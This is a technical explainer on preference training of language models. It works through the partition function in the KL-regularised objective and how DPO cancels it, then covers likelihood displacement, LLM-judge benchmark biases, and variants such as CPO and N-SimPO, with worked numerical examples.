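# Normalising rewards for each prompt in preference-based alignment of language models

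## Preference training and the normalising constant of each prompt

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which developers adjust a language model to fit judgements about which of its answers are better. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a full answer, called a completion, is the product of these probabilities along the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model π produces completion y in response to prompt x. For any one prompt, these probabilities sum to one across all completions, so training can make one completion more probable only by making others less probable.

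Developers usually begin with a model that has learned to answer prompts by imitating examples. They keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model π_ref, and train a second copy, π_θ, by adjusting its parameters θ. They guide the training with one of two kinds of judgement. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two completions, one labelled as preferred (y_w, for "winner") and the other as rejected (y_l, for "loser"). A scalar reward r(x,y) is a single number for the quality of one completion y to a prompt x.

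The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It supposes that every completion has some underlying reward and that the chance of one completion beating another depends on their rewards as follows:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73.1% and a lead of two gives 88.1%. Developers can train a network, the reward model, on a large set of labelled pairs to output rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Its loss on one pair is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding five points to the reward of every completion of a prompt would not change it.

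### The objective and its solution

Once rewards are available, the obvious plan is to train the model to earn as much reward as possible. Left to itself, that plan goes wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for holding the model back: a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and an unconstrained model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt, training looks for the π that maximises

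E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over completions drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same completions, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The temperature β sets the price of moving: a large β keeps the model near the reference, and a small one allows large changes.

This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra reach it. Put both terms under one average, which gives E[r − β log(π/π_ref)]. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

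−β · E[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because the weights exp(r/β) have upset the sum. Call that sum the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective turns into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Nothing that training does to π can alter the first term. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when π equals π* (a fact that mathematicians call Gibbs' inequality). So π* is the ideal model. Rafailov and colleagues prove the result in this way. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gets there by calculus instead, differentiating the objective with a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. In that version 1/Z(x) first appears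 as an unknown constant, and the requirement then fixes its value.

By the same algebra, the KL term is zero at the optimum and the objective equals β log Z(x). This quantity, the prompt constant V(x), is the best score any model can reach on prompt x after the penalty is subtracted. It has the units of a reward, and Rafailov and colleagues also call it a soft value.

### An example with three completions

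Suppose that a prompt has only three possible completions, A, B and C, and that β = 1.

| Completion | Reference probability | Reward r | Reference probability × exp(r) | Ideal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | Z = 2.793 | 1.000 | |

The prompt constant is V = log 2.793 = 1.027. The last column gives the log-ratio, log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which is how much ideal training raises or lowers a completion's log-probability. Each entry is the completion's reward minus 1.027.

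Completion B has a reward of 1, which is above the reference model's average of 0.7, but its probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292. A completion gains probability only if its reward exceeds V(x), and B's reward is just below it. Whether a reward of 1 raises a completion's probability therefore depends on the other completions the model could give for that prompt.

The example also confirms that V can be read as the best attainable score. The ideal model has an average reward of 1.350 and a KL penalty of 0.323, so its score is 1.027. A model identical to the reference would score 0.7, with no penalty. A model that always chose C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.609, for a score of 0.391.

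With β = 10, the ideal probabilities are 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227, barely different from the reference probabilities, and V is 0.731, close to the reference model's average reward. With β = 0.1, the ideal probability of completion C is above 99.99% and V rises to 1.839, close to the highest reward. Adding five points to all three rewards raises V by five but doesn't change the ideal probabilities.

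A pointwise loss, which gives each completion its own target, has to include the constant. Suppose a loss leaves it out and trains β times the log-ratio to equal the reward. The target probabilities would then be 0.5 for A, the same as its old probability, 0.815 for B and 1.478 for C. No model can meet these targets, because they add up to 2.793, which is Z, instead of 1.

### Why nobody sums the partition function

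Calculating the normalising constant exactly requires a probability and a reward for every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 completions that are exactly 100 tokens long. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore treat enumerating them as impractical in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

Because π_ref supplies the weights in the sum, Z(x) can also be written as an average, as *Learning When to Think* makes explicit. It is the mean of exp(r(x,y)/β) over completions drawn from the reference model, so it can be estimated by sampling a few completions, scoring them and averaging the exponentiated rewards. The estimate is right on average but varies widely between samples, since the exponential lets a rare completion with a high reward supply most of the total. In the example, three draws miss C about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). If they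 are A, A and B, the estimate of Z is 1.573 and the true value is 2.793, which is a tolerable error. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the same three draws put Z too low by a factor of about 13,000, and V at 0.890 instead of 1.839. The best completions of a real model are usually much rarer than one in five, so three draws would miss them even more often.

Reinforcement learning, the older route to the ideal model, avoids computing the sum by learning from sampled completions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates completions during training, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The constant does not affect where training ends up, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that unless some such term is subtracted from the rewards, the updates can vary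 so much from sample to sample that learning becomes unstable. Practitioners have either trained a separate value network, itself hard to optimise, to supply this term, or subtracted the reward of one human-written completion, which is in effect a single-sample estimate of the constant.

### How direct preference optimization cancels the constant

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the ideal solution and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

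r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

A reward is β times a log-ratio plus the prompt constant. The log-ratio is cheap, since a model can compute the probability of any given completion in one pass, and the constant is the part that nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same V(x). In the subtraction it disappears:

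r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

The remaining step is to put the model under training, π_θ, in the place of the ideal one and to fit it to the labelled pairs exactly as one would fit a reward model. Averaged over the data, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Each preference pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its two in advance, as Lambert recommends in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF. Training uses no reward model and generates no text. Xiao and colleagues count two models in memory during training, compared with four in classic RLHF.

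In the example, when C is compared with B, the model starts by predicting a 50% chance that C wins, because π_θ equals π_ref and both log-ratios are zero. At the ideal model the log-ratios are 0.973 and −0.027. Their difference is exactly 1, so the predicted chance is σ(1) = 73.1%, which is what the rewards of 2 and 1 imply. The gradient of the loss pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down with a weight of β σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. This weight is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. If labellers choose C in 73.1% of comparisons, those pairs push towards C with a weight of 0.269, while the other 26.9% push towards B with a weight of 0.731. The total push is then equal in both directions, so training settles at the ideal model.

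The ideal model's implicit rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, while the true ones are 0, 1 and 2. The differences between rewards are correct, but each reward is off by V. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality: among all the reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has a partition function equal to one, and the ideal model's log-ratios equal that reward function. But the theorem applies to the ideal model, whereas a real model is trained on only some pairs. A pairwise loss depends only on differences, so it is the same for any probabilities with the right gap between them. These include probabilities at which the preferred completion has itself become less probable, a problem known as likelihood displacement.

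Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better in experiments on models of up to six billion parameters. Its summaries of Reddit posts won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The method spread quickly once open-source developers had found suitable data for it. Lambert reports that the 2025 open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used DPO, and that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined it with a second loss. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that the choice among its many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

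### All completions or a few candidates

Datasets contain only a few completions for each prompt, and a sum over those few is not Z(x), though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that the dataset holds only B and C. Normalising the ideal weights over these two gives B a share of 0.356 and C a share of 0.644. These are the correct shares of their combined probability, but they do not determine that combined probability. It is 0.5 under the reference model and 0.821 under the ideal model, and the second figure cannot be calculated from B and C alone because it also depends on A.

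Rafailov and colleagues extend DPO to a candidate set. The Plackett–Luce model generalises Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as successive choices from the remaining candidates. For the ranking C, B, A in the example, C comes first with probability exp(2)/(exp(0) + exp(1) + exp(2)) = 0.665, B then beats A with probability 0.731, and the product is 0.486. The denominators sum over the listed candidates and contain no reference probabilities. V(x) cancels from the ranking's probability just as it does for a pair, so it stays unknown.

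Researchers have dealt with the constant in several other ways. Some keep the pairwise loss and add a penalty for changes in the total probability of the two completions. Others turn the scores of a candidate set into target shares and train the model to reproduce them. Others subtract the average over several completions of the same prompt, which removes any constant they share. One can also estimate Z(x) from the rewards of sampled completions and use the estimate in a pointwise loss. Direct Reward Optimization trains a second model alongside the policy to predict V(x). Finally, one can transform the rewards, for instance into ranks among the reference model's completions, so that the constant is known before training begins.

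### The usual data and measures

Comparisons between these objectives rely heavily on one benchmark and one dataset, *UltraFeedback*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and obtained four completions for each from a pool of 17 models, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then scored every completion from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 255,864 scored completions, from which they count 340,025 preference pairs. The dataset suits these comparisons because it supports both pairwise losses, which use only the order of two completions, and objectives that can use the scores of all four.

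When building UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 all four completions of a prompt at once so that it would apply one standard to them. The scores are therefore probably more reliable for comparing completions of the same prompt than as absolute levels across prompts. The completions come from a mixture of other models, so the average of exp(r/β) over the four is not an estimate of the normalising constant Z(x), which requires draws from the reference model. Some researchers instead sample new completions from their own model and score those.

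The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 prompts, which *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) traces to five older collections, including Self-Instruct, Open Assistant and Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model under test answers each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answer against one it wrote itself. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. The first version compared answers with those of a much weaker model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which GPT-4 beat 95.3% of the time according to the leaderboard on the benchmark's software package page, *alpaca eval*.

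Raw win rates favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model being tested, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. With this correction, the win rates for the same two instructions were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction can also reverse a ranking. A Mistral model trained with DPO (and allowed to pick the best of 16 answers) dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3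 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The length-controlled rate is therefore more informative for comparing training objectives, since one objective may beat another on the raw rate merely by producing longer text.

It is less clear how well either rate tracks human opinion. Dubois and colleagues compared them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and found that length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. LMSYS, the organisation behind the Arena, measured 0.908 on 20 top models in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Models of similar strength are harder to rank, and variants of one training method are often very similar.

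Two papers that both report AlpacaEval results may not be reporting the same quantity. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) kept the 805 prompts but used GPT-4o as judge, and warns against comparing its rates with the public leaderboard or with other papers. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used a smaller judge, GPT-4.1 mini, compared each model with its own untrained version, and reported only raw win rates. Sampling error also makes small differences hard to interpret. In the GPT-4o study, the standard error of a raw win rate was as high as 1.9 points, so a lead of one or two points means little. The software reports a much smaller error for the controlled rate, at most 0.26, but this describes the fit of the regression and leaves out the variation due to the choice of prompts.

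All these numbers come from using a language model as a judge. The case for this practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. But the wording of the judge's instructions can change the outcome. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked for concision. Human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time, so GPT-4 picked the wrong winner under the simple prompt.

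Newer judges have different faults. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the order of the two answers now hardly matters. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five judges strongly favoured an answer in markdown (with headings, lists and bold type) over the same content in plain prose, whereas two human annotators, on a small sample of 30 pairs, chose markdown only 57% of the time on average. Length control does not correct for this formatting bias. The usual set-up is also somewhat circular, since GPT-4 scored the training data in UltraFeedback and a model of the same family judges AlpacaEval 2. An objective that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely, including its preference for certain formatting,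 will tend to score better on the benchmark whether or not people would prefer the resulting answers.

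## What pairwise losses leave undetermined when the constant cancels

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt's constant cancels. Whether the loss leaves anything else undetermined depends on how many of the prompt's completions are compared in the training data.

As the example with completions A, B and C showed, adding the same amount to all the rewards of a prompt does not change the ideal model. This is true of any amount c(x), because adding it multiplies each weight exp(r/β) and the sum of the weights, Z(x), by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when each weight is divided by the sum.

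Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt. Preference data cannot distinguish equivalent rewards, but there is no need to distinguish them because they all lead to the same ideal model.

In the earlier example, completions A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1. Suppose that labellers compare C with A and B with A often enough to reveal both reward differences. The first comparison fixes the ratio of C's probability to A's at (0.2/0.5) × exp(2) = 2.956, and the second fixes the ratio of B's to A's at (0.3/0.5) × exp(1) = 1.631. Since the probabilities sum to one, A must have 1/(1 + 1.631 + 2.956) = 0.179, which puts B at 0.292 and C at 0.529. These are the ideal model's probabilities, obtained without computing Z. Cancelling the constant loses no information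 here because a chain of comparisons links every completion to every other.

### One comparison, many solutions

Without the comparison between B and A, the data still fix the ratio of C's probability to A's at 2.956, but B can have any probability p between 0 and 1, with A and C sharing the remaining 1 − p in that ratio. The table compares two of these solutions with the reference model. The loss shown is DPO's average loss on C against A when labellers choose C 88.1% of the time, as rewards of 2 for C and 0 for A imply.

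| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| Ideal | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.365 | 1.027 |
| Another solution | 0.051 | 0.800 | 0.149 | 0.365 | 0.474 |

The last two models both reach the lowest possible loss. Yet the third does worse on the objective that DPO is supposed to optimise than the reference model did before training. It also gives the preferred completion C less probability than the reference model did, as does every solution where B has more than 73.2%. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that training has two probabilities to learn from each pair, but the loss supplies only one equation. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected completions can therefore both rise or both fall.

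It would be natural to suspect that the third model is somehow unnormalised, given that DPO threw away the normalising constant. It is not. A language model produces each next-token distribution with a softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides by their sum. Every such distribution sums to one, and so do the probabilities of all finished completions (provided that every completion ends, which a length limit ensures). Insert the implicit reward r̂(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) into the definition of the partition function:

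Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1

At every step of training, however good or bad the model is, the implicit reward has a partition function of one and a prompt constant of zero. So training cannot raise the implicit rewards of all completions together. It can, however, raise or lower those of the two compared completions by the same amount without changing the pairwise loss, as long as the others move the opposite way. The loss therefore leaves open how much probability the compared completions have between them and where the rest goes. In the example, the rest goes to B, but for a real prompt it can go to any text that the dataset doesn't contain.

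When a dataset labels each pair only once, as many do, the loss on a pair keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that pushing the rejected completion's probability towards zero is then enough to bring the loss towards its lowest value, whatever happens to the preferred completion. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this insensitivity "likelihood underdetermination". They add that the weight on each update fades once the gap is wide, so the loss does not push the preferred completion's probability back up later.

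### Likelihood displacement

None of this proves that training will reach a bad solution. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied how often it does. The paper defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred completions while the loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the completions that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

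Each prompt in their smallest experiment contains a statement, and the model answers with one token to say whether it agrees. The researchers first trained three models to imitate the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest average fall during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
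|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of No, but also yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

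The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability shifted to "yes" with a small letter or a leading space, which is a different token with the same meaning. The harmful cases came from pairs with similar meanings. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

A second experiment shows the same pattern in safety training, where it matters more. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. They drew two completions per request from the model itself, had a judge model mark each one as a refusal or not, and preferred refusals, using a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the requests both completions were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests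 fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on requests held out from training. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness.

Papers that report displacement do not all measure the same thing. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards while training a model on images and text with DPO. The preferred completions' reward rose briefly, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected ones fell to about −25. A positive implicit reward means that a completion is still more probable than under the reference model, so the preferred completions in that run were not displaced by Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the end of training with the beginning. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses the term for a more drastic effect, a tendency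 to drive both completions' probabilities to zero.

### Why the preferred completion falls

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the geometry of the model's internal vectors. At each position, the network turns the text so far into a hidden vector. Each token has its own vector, called the unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of its unembedding with the hidden vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, they mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token.

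In a one-dimensional toy version, a token's position measures how affirmative it is, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves the hidden vector in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1, which is towards Yes. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes, one unit of movement changes them to 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. No is now 46 times as probable as Never, up from 17, so the loss has fallen. A second unit of movement raises the probability of Yes to 0.86.

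For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). To compute it, they sum the hidden vectors along each completion, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred completion's sum. To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset. The probability of the preferred completions fell further on subsets with higher scores, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subset. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits separating the texts and the inner product of their last hidden vectors, did not predict the falls.

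Filtering pairs by this score also helped in the refusal experiment. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates more than adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred completions. The correction was necessary because the rejected completion is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, so the raw score may partly reflect length.

Researchers have proposed several other causes of displacement, but Razin and colleagues' small experiments suggest that most of them aren't necessary for it to occur. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) points to the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. In its experiments with IPO (a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap), the preferred completions gained probability when the dataset was small. However, displacement also occurs when a model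 with eight billion parameters is trained on a single pair. Others blamed the imitation stage before preference training, but displacement occurs without that stage too. Ren and Sutherland suggested a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the rejected token moves its probability mainly to tokens that were already likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never loses probability in the simplified model behind this suggestion, where the hidden vector stays fixed. All of these factors could still make displacement worse, and Razin and colleagues' analysis allows for additional training examples having this effect.

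Guo and colleagues look at the loss itself. They show that if completions y₁ and y₂ are drawn at random from a distribution μ, DPO's loss has the same gradient as

−β E[s(y) log π_θ(y|x)] + ½ E[KL(½ ‖ σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)))]

Here s(y) is the chance that y beats a random rival, minus one half. The first term raises completions that usually win and lowers those that usually lose. The second compares a probability of one half with σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂), so it penalises any difference between the two implicit rewards, whatever the labels. If the pairs range over all completions, this penalty is zero only when the model equals the reference. In practice DPO estimates the penalty from the labelled pairs alone, so it limits only the difference between the two implicit rewards within each pair.

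Guo and colleagues prove that with the full penalty restored, the probabilities of all unlabelled completions at the optimum (if one exists) differ from the reference model's by the same factor, while winners have a larger factor and losers a smaller one. The factors average to one when weighted by the reference probabilities, so the largest must be above one. With a single labelled pair, the largest factor is the winner's, so the winner's probability must rise. The penalty can't be computed over all texts, so their method treats all unlabelled completions as a single item, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. They report results at least as good as DPO's.

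This weak-regularisation account and the account from similar pairs explain different things, and both are probably right. The gap in the loss explains why training does not penalise a fall in the preferred completion's probability. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) had earlier proposed much the same hypothesis. But this gap exists for every pair, and Razin and colleagues found pairs for which the preferred completion became more probable. Whether the probability rises or falls for a given pair seems to depend on the network, and their score is the best predictor of this in these experiments.

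### Does it matter if the answers improve?

Displacement is common in DPO training, yet many models have become better chatbots through DPO. Razin and colleagues therefore infer that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following.

A fall in a preferred completion's log-probability is weak evidence of harm unless one also knows which completions have become more probable. A chatbot does not need to reproduce the exact wording of a preferred completion. A text of a few hundred tokens has a minute probability both before and after training, and users notice only whether the answers they get are better. Even ideal training lowers the probability of some preferred completions, as it does for B in the example, although B usually beats A. A dataset whose preferred completions are mediocre by the standards of the model being trained should produce falls of this kind.

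The reply is much weaker where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and connects this with displacement, since few completions to such prompts are correct. That connection is plausible but looser than it sounds, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways, and moving probability from one wording to another does no damage. The refusal experiment is more direct evidence, because the researchers measured both the falling probability of the preferred refusals and the growing number of harmful answers. It also used the model's own completions, which tend to produce similar pairs. Developers often do the same when they continue training a model that is already fairly good.

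### Whether DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different doubt, about the ratio that the pairwise loss does determine. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred completion minus that of the rejected one. From the formula for the ideal model,

δ* = δ_ref + (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if δ* is positive for every pair, meaning that the ideal model gives the preferred completion a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the rejected completion is so much more probable under the reference model that the reward difference, divided by β, cannot make up for it. In the example with β = 10, δ_ref for C against A is −0.916 and the reward adds only 0.2. The ideal model therefore gives A a probability of 0.465 and C a probability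 of 0.227, although people prefer C.

They are right that this can happen, but DPO and RLHF still reach the same solution. If labellers choose C over A 88.1% of the time, DPO's loss with β = 10 is lowest when 10 × (δ − δ_ref) = 2. That gives δ = −0.716, exactly the RLHF solution. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ*, and that RLHF's own optimum also prefers the rejected completion in these cases. To prove that the objectives differ, they take the ideal model, shift some probability from the rejected completion to the preferred one and show that DPO's loss falls. This step does not rely on the failed condition and works for any pair that always gets the same label, because a wider gap then always lowers the loss. Fitting a reward model to the same one-sided labels would also push its rewards apart without limit.

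In practice, DPO that starts from a poor reference model can reduce its loss a good deal while the rejected completion remains more probable, and its updates weaken as the reward margin grows. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term averaged 0.20, whereas δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably reflects length, since every additional token lowers a completion's log-probability, so the percentage of violations is a weaker measure of the reference model's quality than it seems.

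Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for large δ to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted inside the logistic function:

L_CPO = −log σ( β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The setting γ controls the size of the margin. The formula as written cannot work for long answers, because 1/π_ref would be far larger than every other term. For a completion of 100 tokens with an average probability of one half per token, it is about 10^30. A working version presumably rescales these probabilities.

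Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 13.5% for the original model. CPO's 1.5-point lead over DPO could easily be noise. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, CPO won 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, and their 90% confidence intervals do not overlap.

The gap was much wider when the researchers deliberately degraded the reference model by training it to imitate rejected completions from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran each method on the remainder. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO's length-controlled rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is decent evidence that a margin helps when the reference model is bad. It doesn't show that RLHF would have done better than DPO, since RLHF is tied to the same reference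 model and was not tested.

CPO also leaves the pair's combined probability undetermined, because its loss still depends on the model under training only through δ_θ. A margin changes only the ratio that training aims for. The model with probabilities of 0.051, 0.800 and 0.149 already satisfies Yang and colleagues' condition for C against A, even though four-fifths of its answers are B, which does not appear in the data.

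## Holding the total probability of the compared completions steady

A pairwise loss sets the gap between two completions but lets their combined probability drift, and in practice it often falls. One remedy is to add a penalty for any change in the combined probability. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, Im, Danieli and colleagues tried this with DPO and a related loss, SimPO, and named the results N-DPO and N-SimPO. Their work comes from Apple, and the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists it as *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*.

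### The penalty

The penalty uses a length-normalised probability. For a completion of |y| tokens, this is

π̄(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|)

or the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 have a product of 0.135, whose cube root is 0.513. For each preference pair, the training loss gains the term

R = λ [ log( (π̄_θ(y_w|x) + π̄_θ(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]²

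It is zero when the pair's total equals the reference model's total, and it grows when the total moves in either direction. The setting λ controls its strength. Im and colleagues tried values up to 0.1.

Without length normalisation, the penalty would depend almost entirely on one of the two completions. Suppose that the preferred completion has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.5 in both. Their raw probabilities are roughly 10^-60 and 10^-30, so their sum equals the rejected completion's probability to about 30 significant figures. The penalty would then hold the rejected completion's probability steady and have almost no effect on the preferred one's. With length normalisation, the sum uses the geometric means instead, so each completion contributes 0.5.

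The drawback is that geometric means are not probabilities and do not sum to one over all completions. If both completions have 100 tokens, and the preferred one's mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the penalty stays at zero even though the pair's actual probability grows by a factor of about 40 million. The penalty therefore keeps the pair's typical token probability steady, but only loosely conserves its share of the total probability.

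N-DPO adds the penalty to a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of its completion. It therefore differs from ordinary DPO in two ways, so differences between their results may not be due to the penalty alone.

N-SimPO adds the same penalty to the loss that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

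SimPO has no reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and γ is a margin by which the preferred completion should lead. The argument for this design is that a chatbot generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference model. Meng and colleagues looked at training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward. In almost half of them, the rejected completion had the higher average log-probability. SimPO beat DPO in all four of their set-ups, by 3.8 to 6.4 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Its performance depended heavily on dividing by length. In one Mistral set-up, removing that division cut the win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, as the model drifted into long and repetitive text. Setting γ to zero instead cut it to 16.8%.

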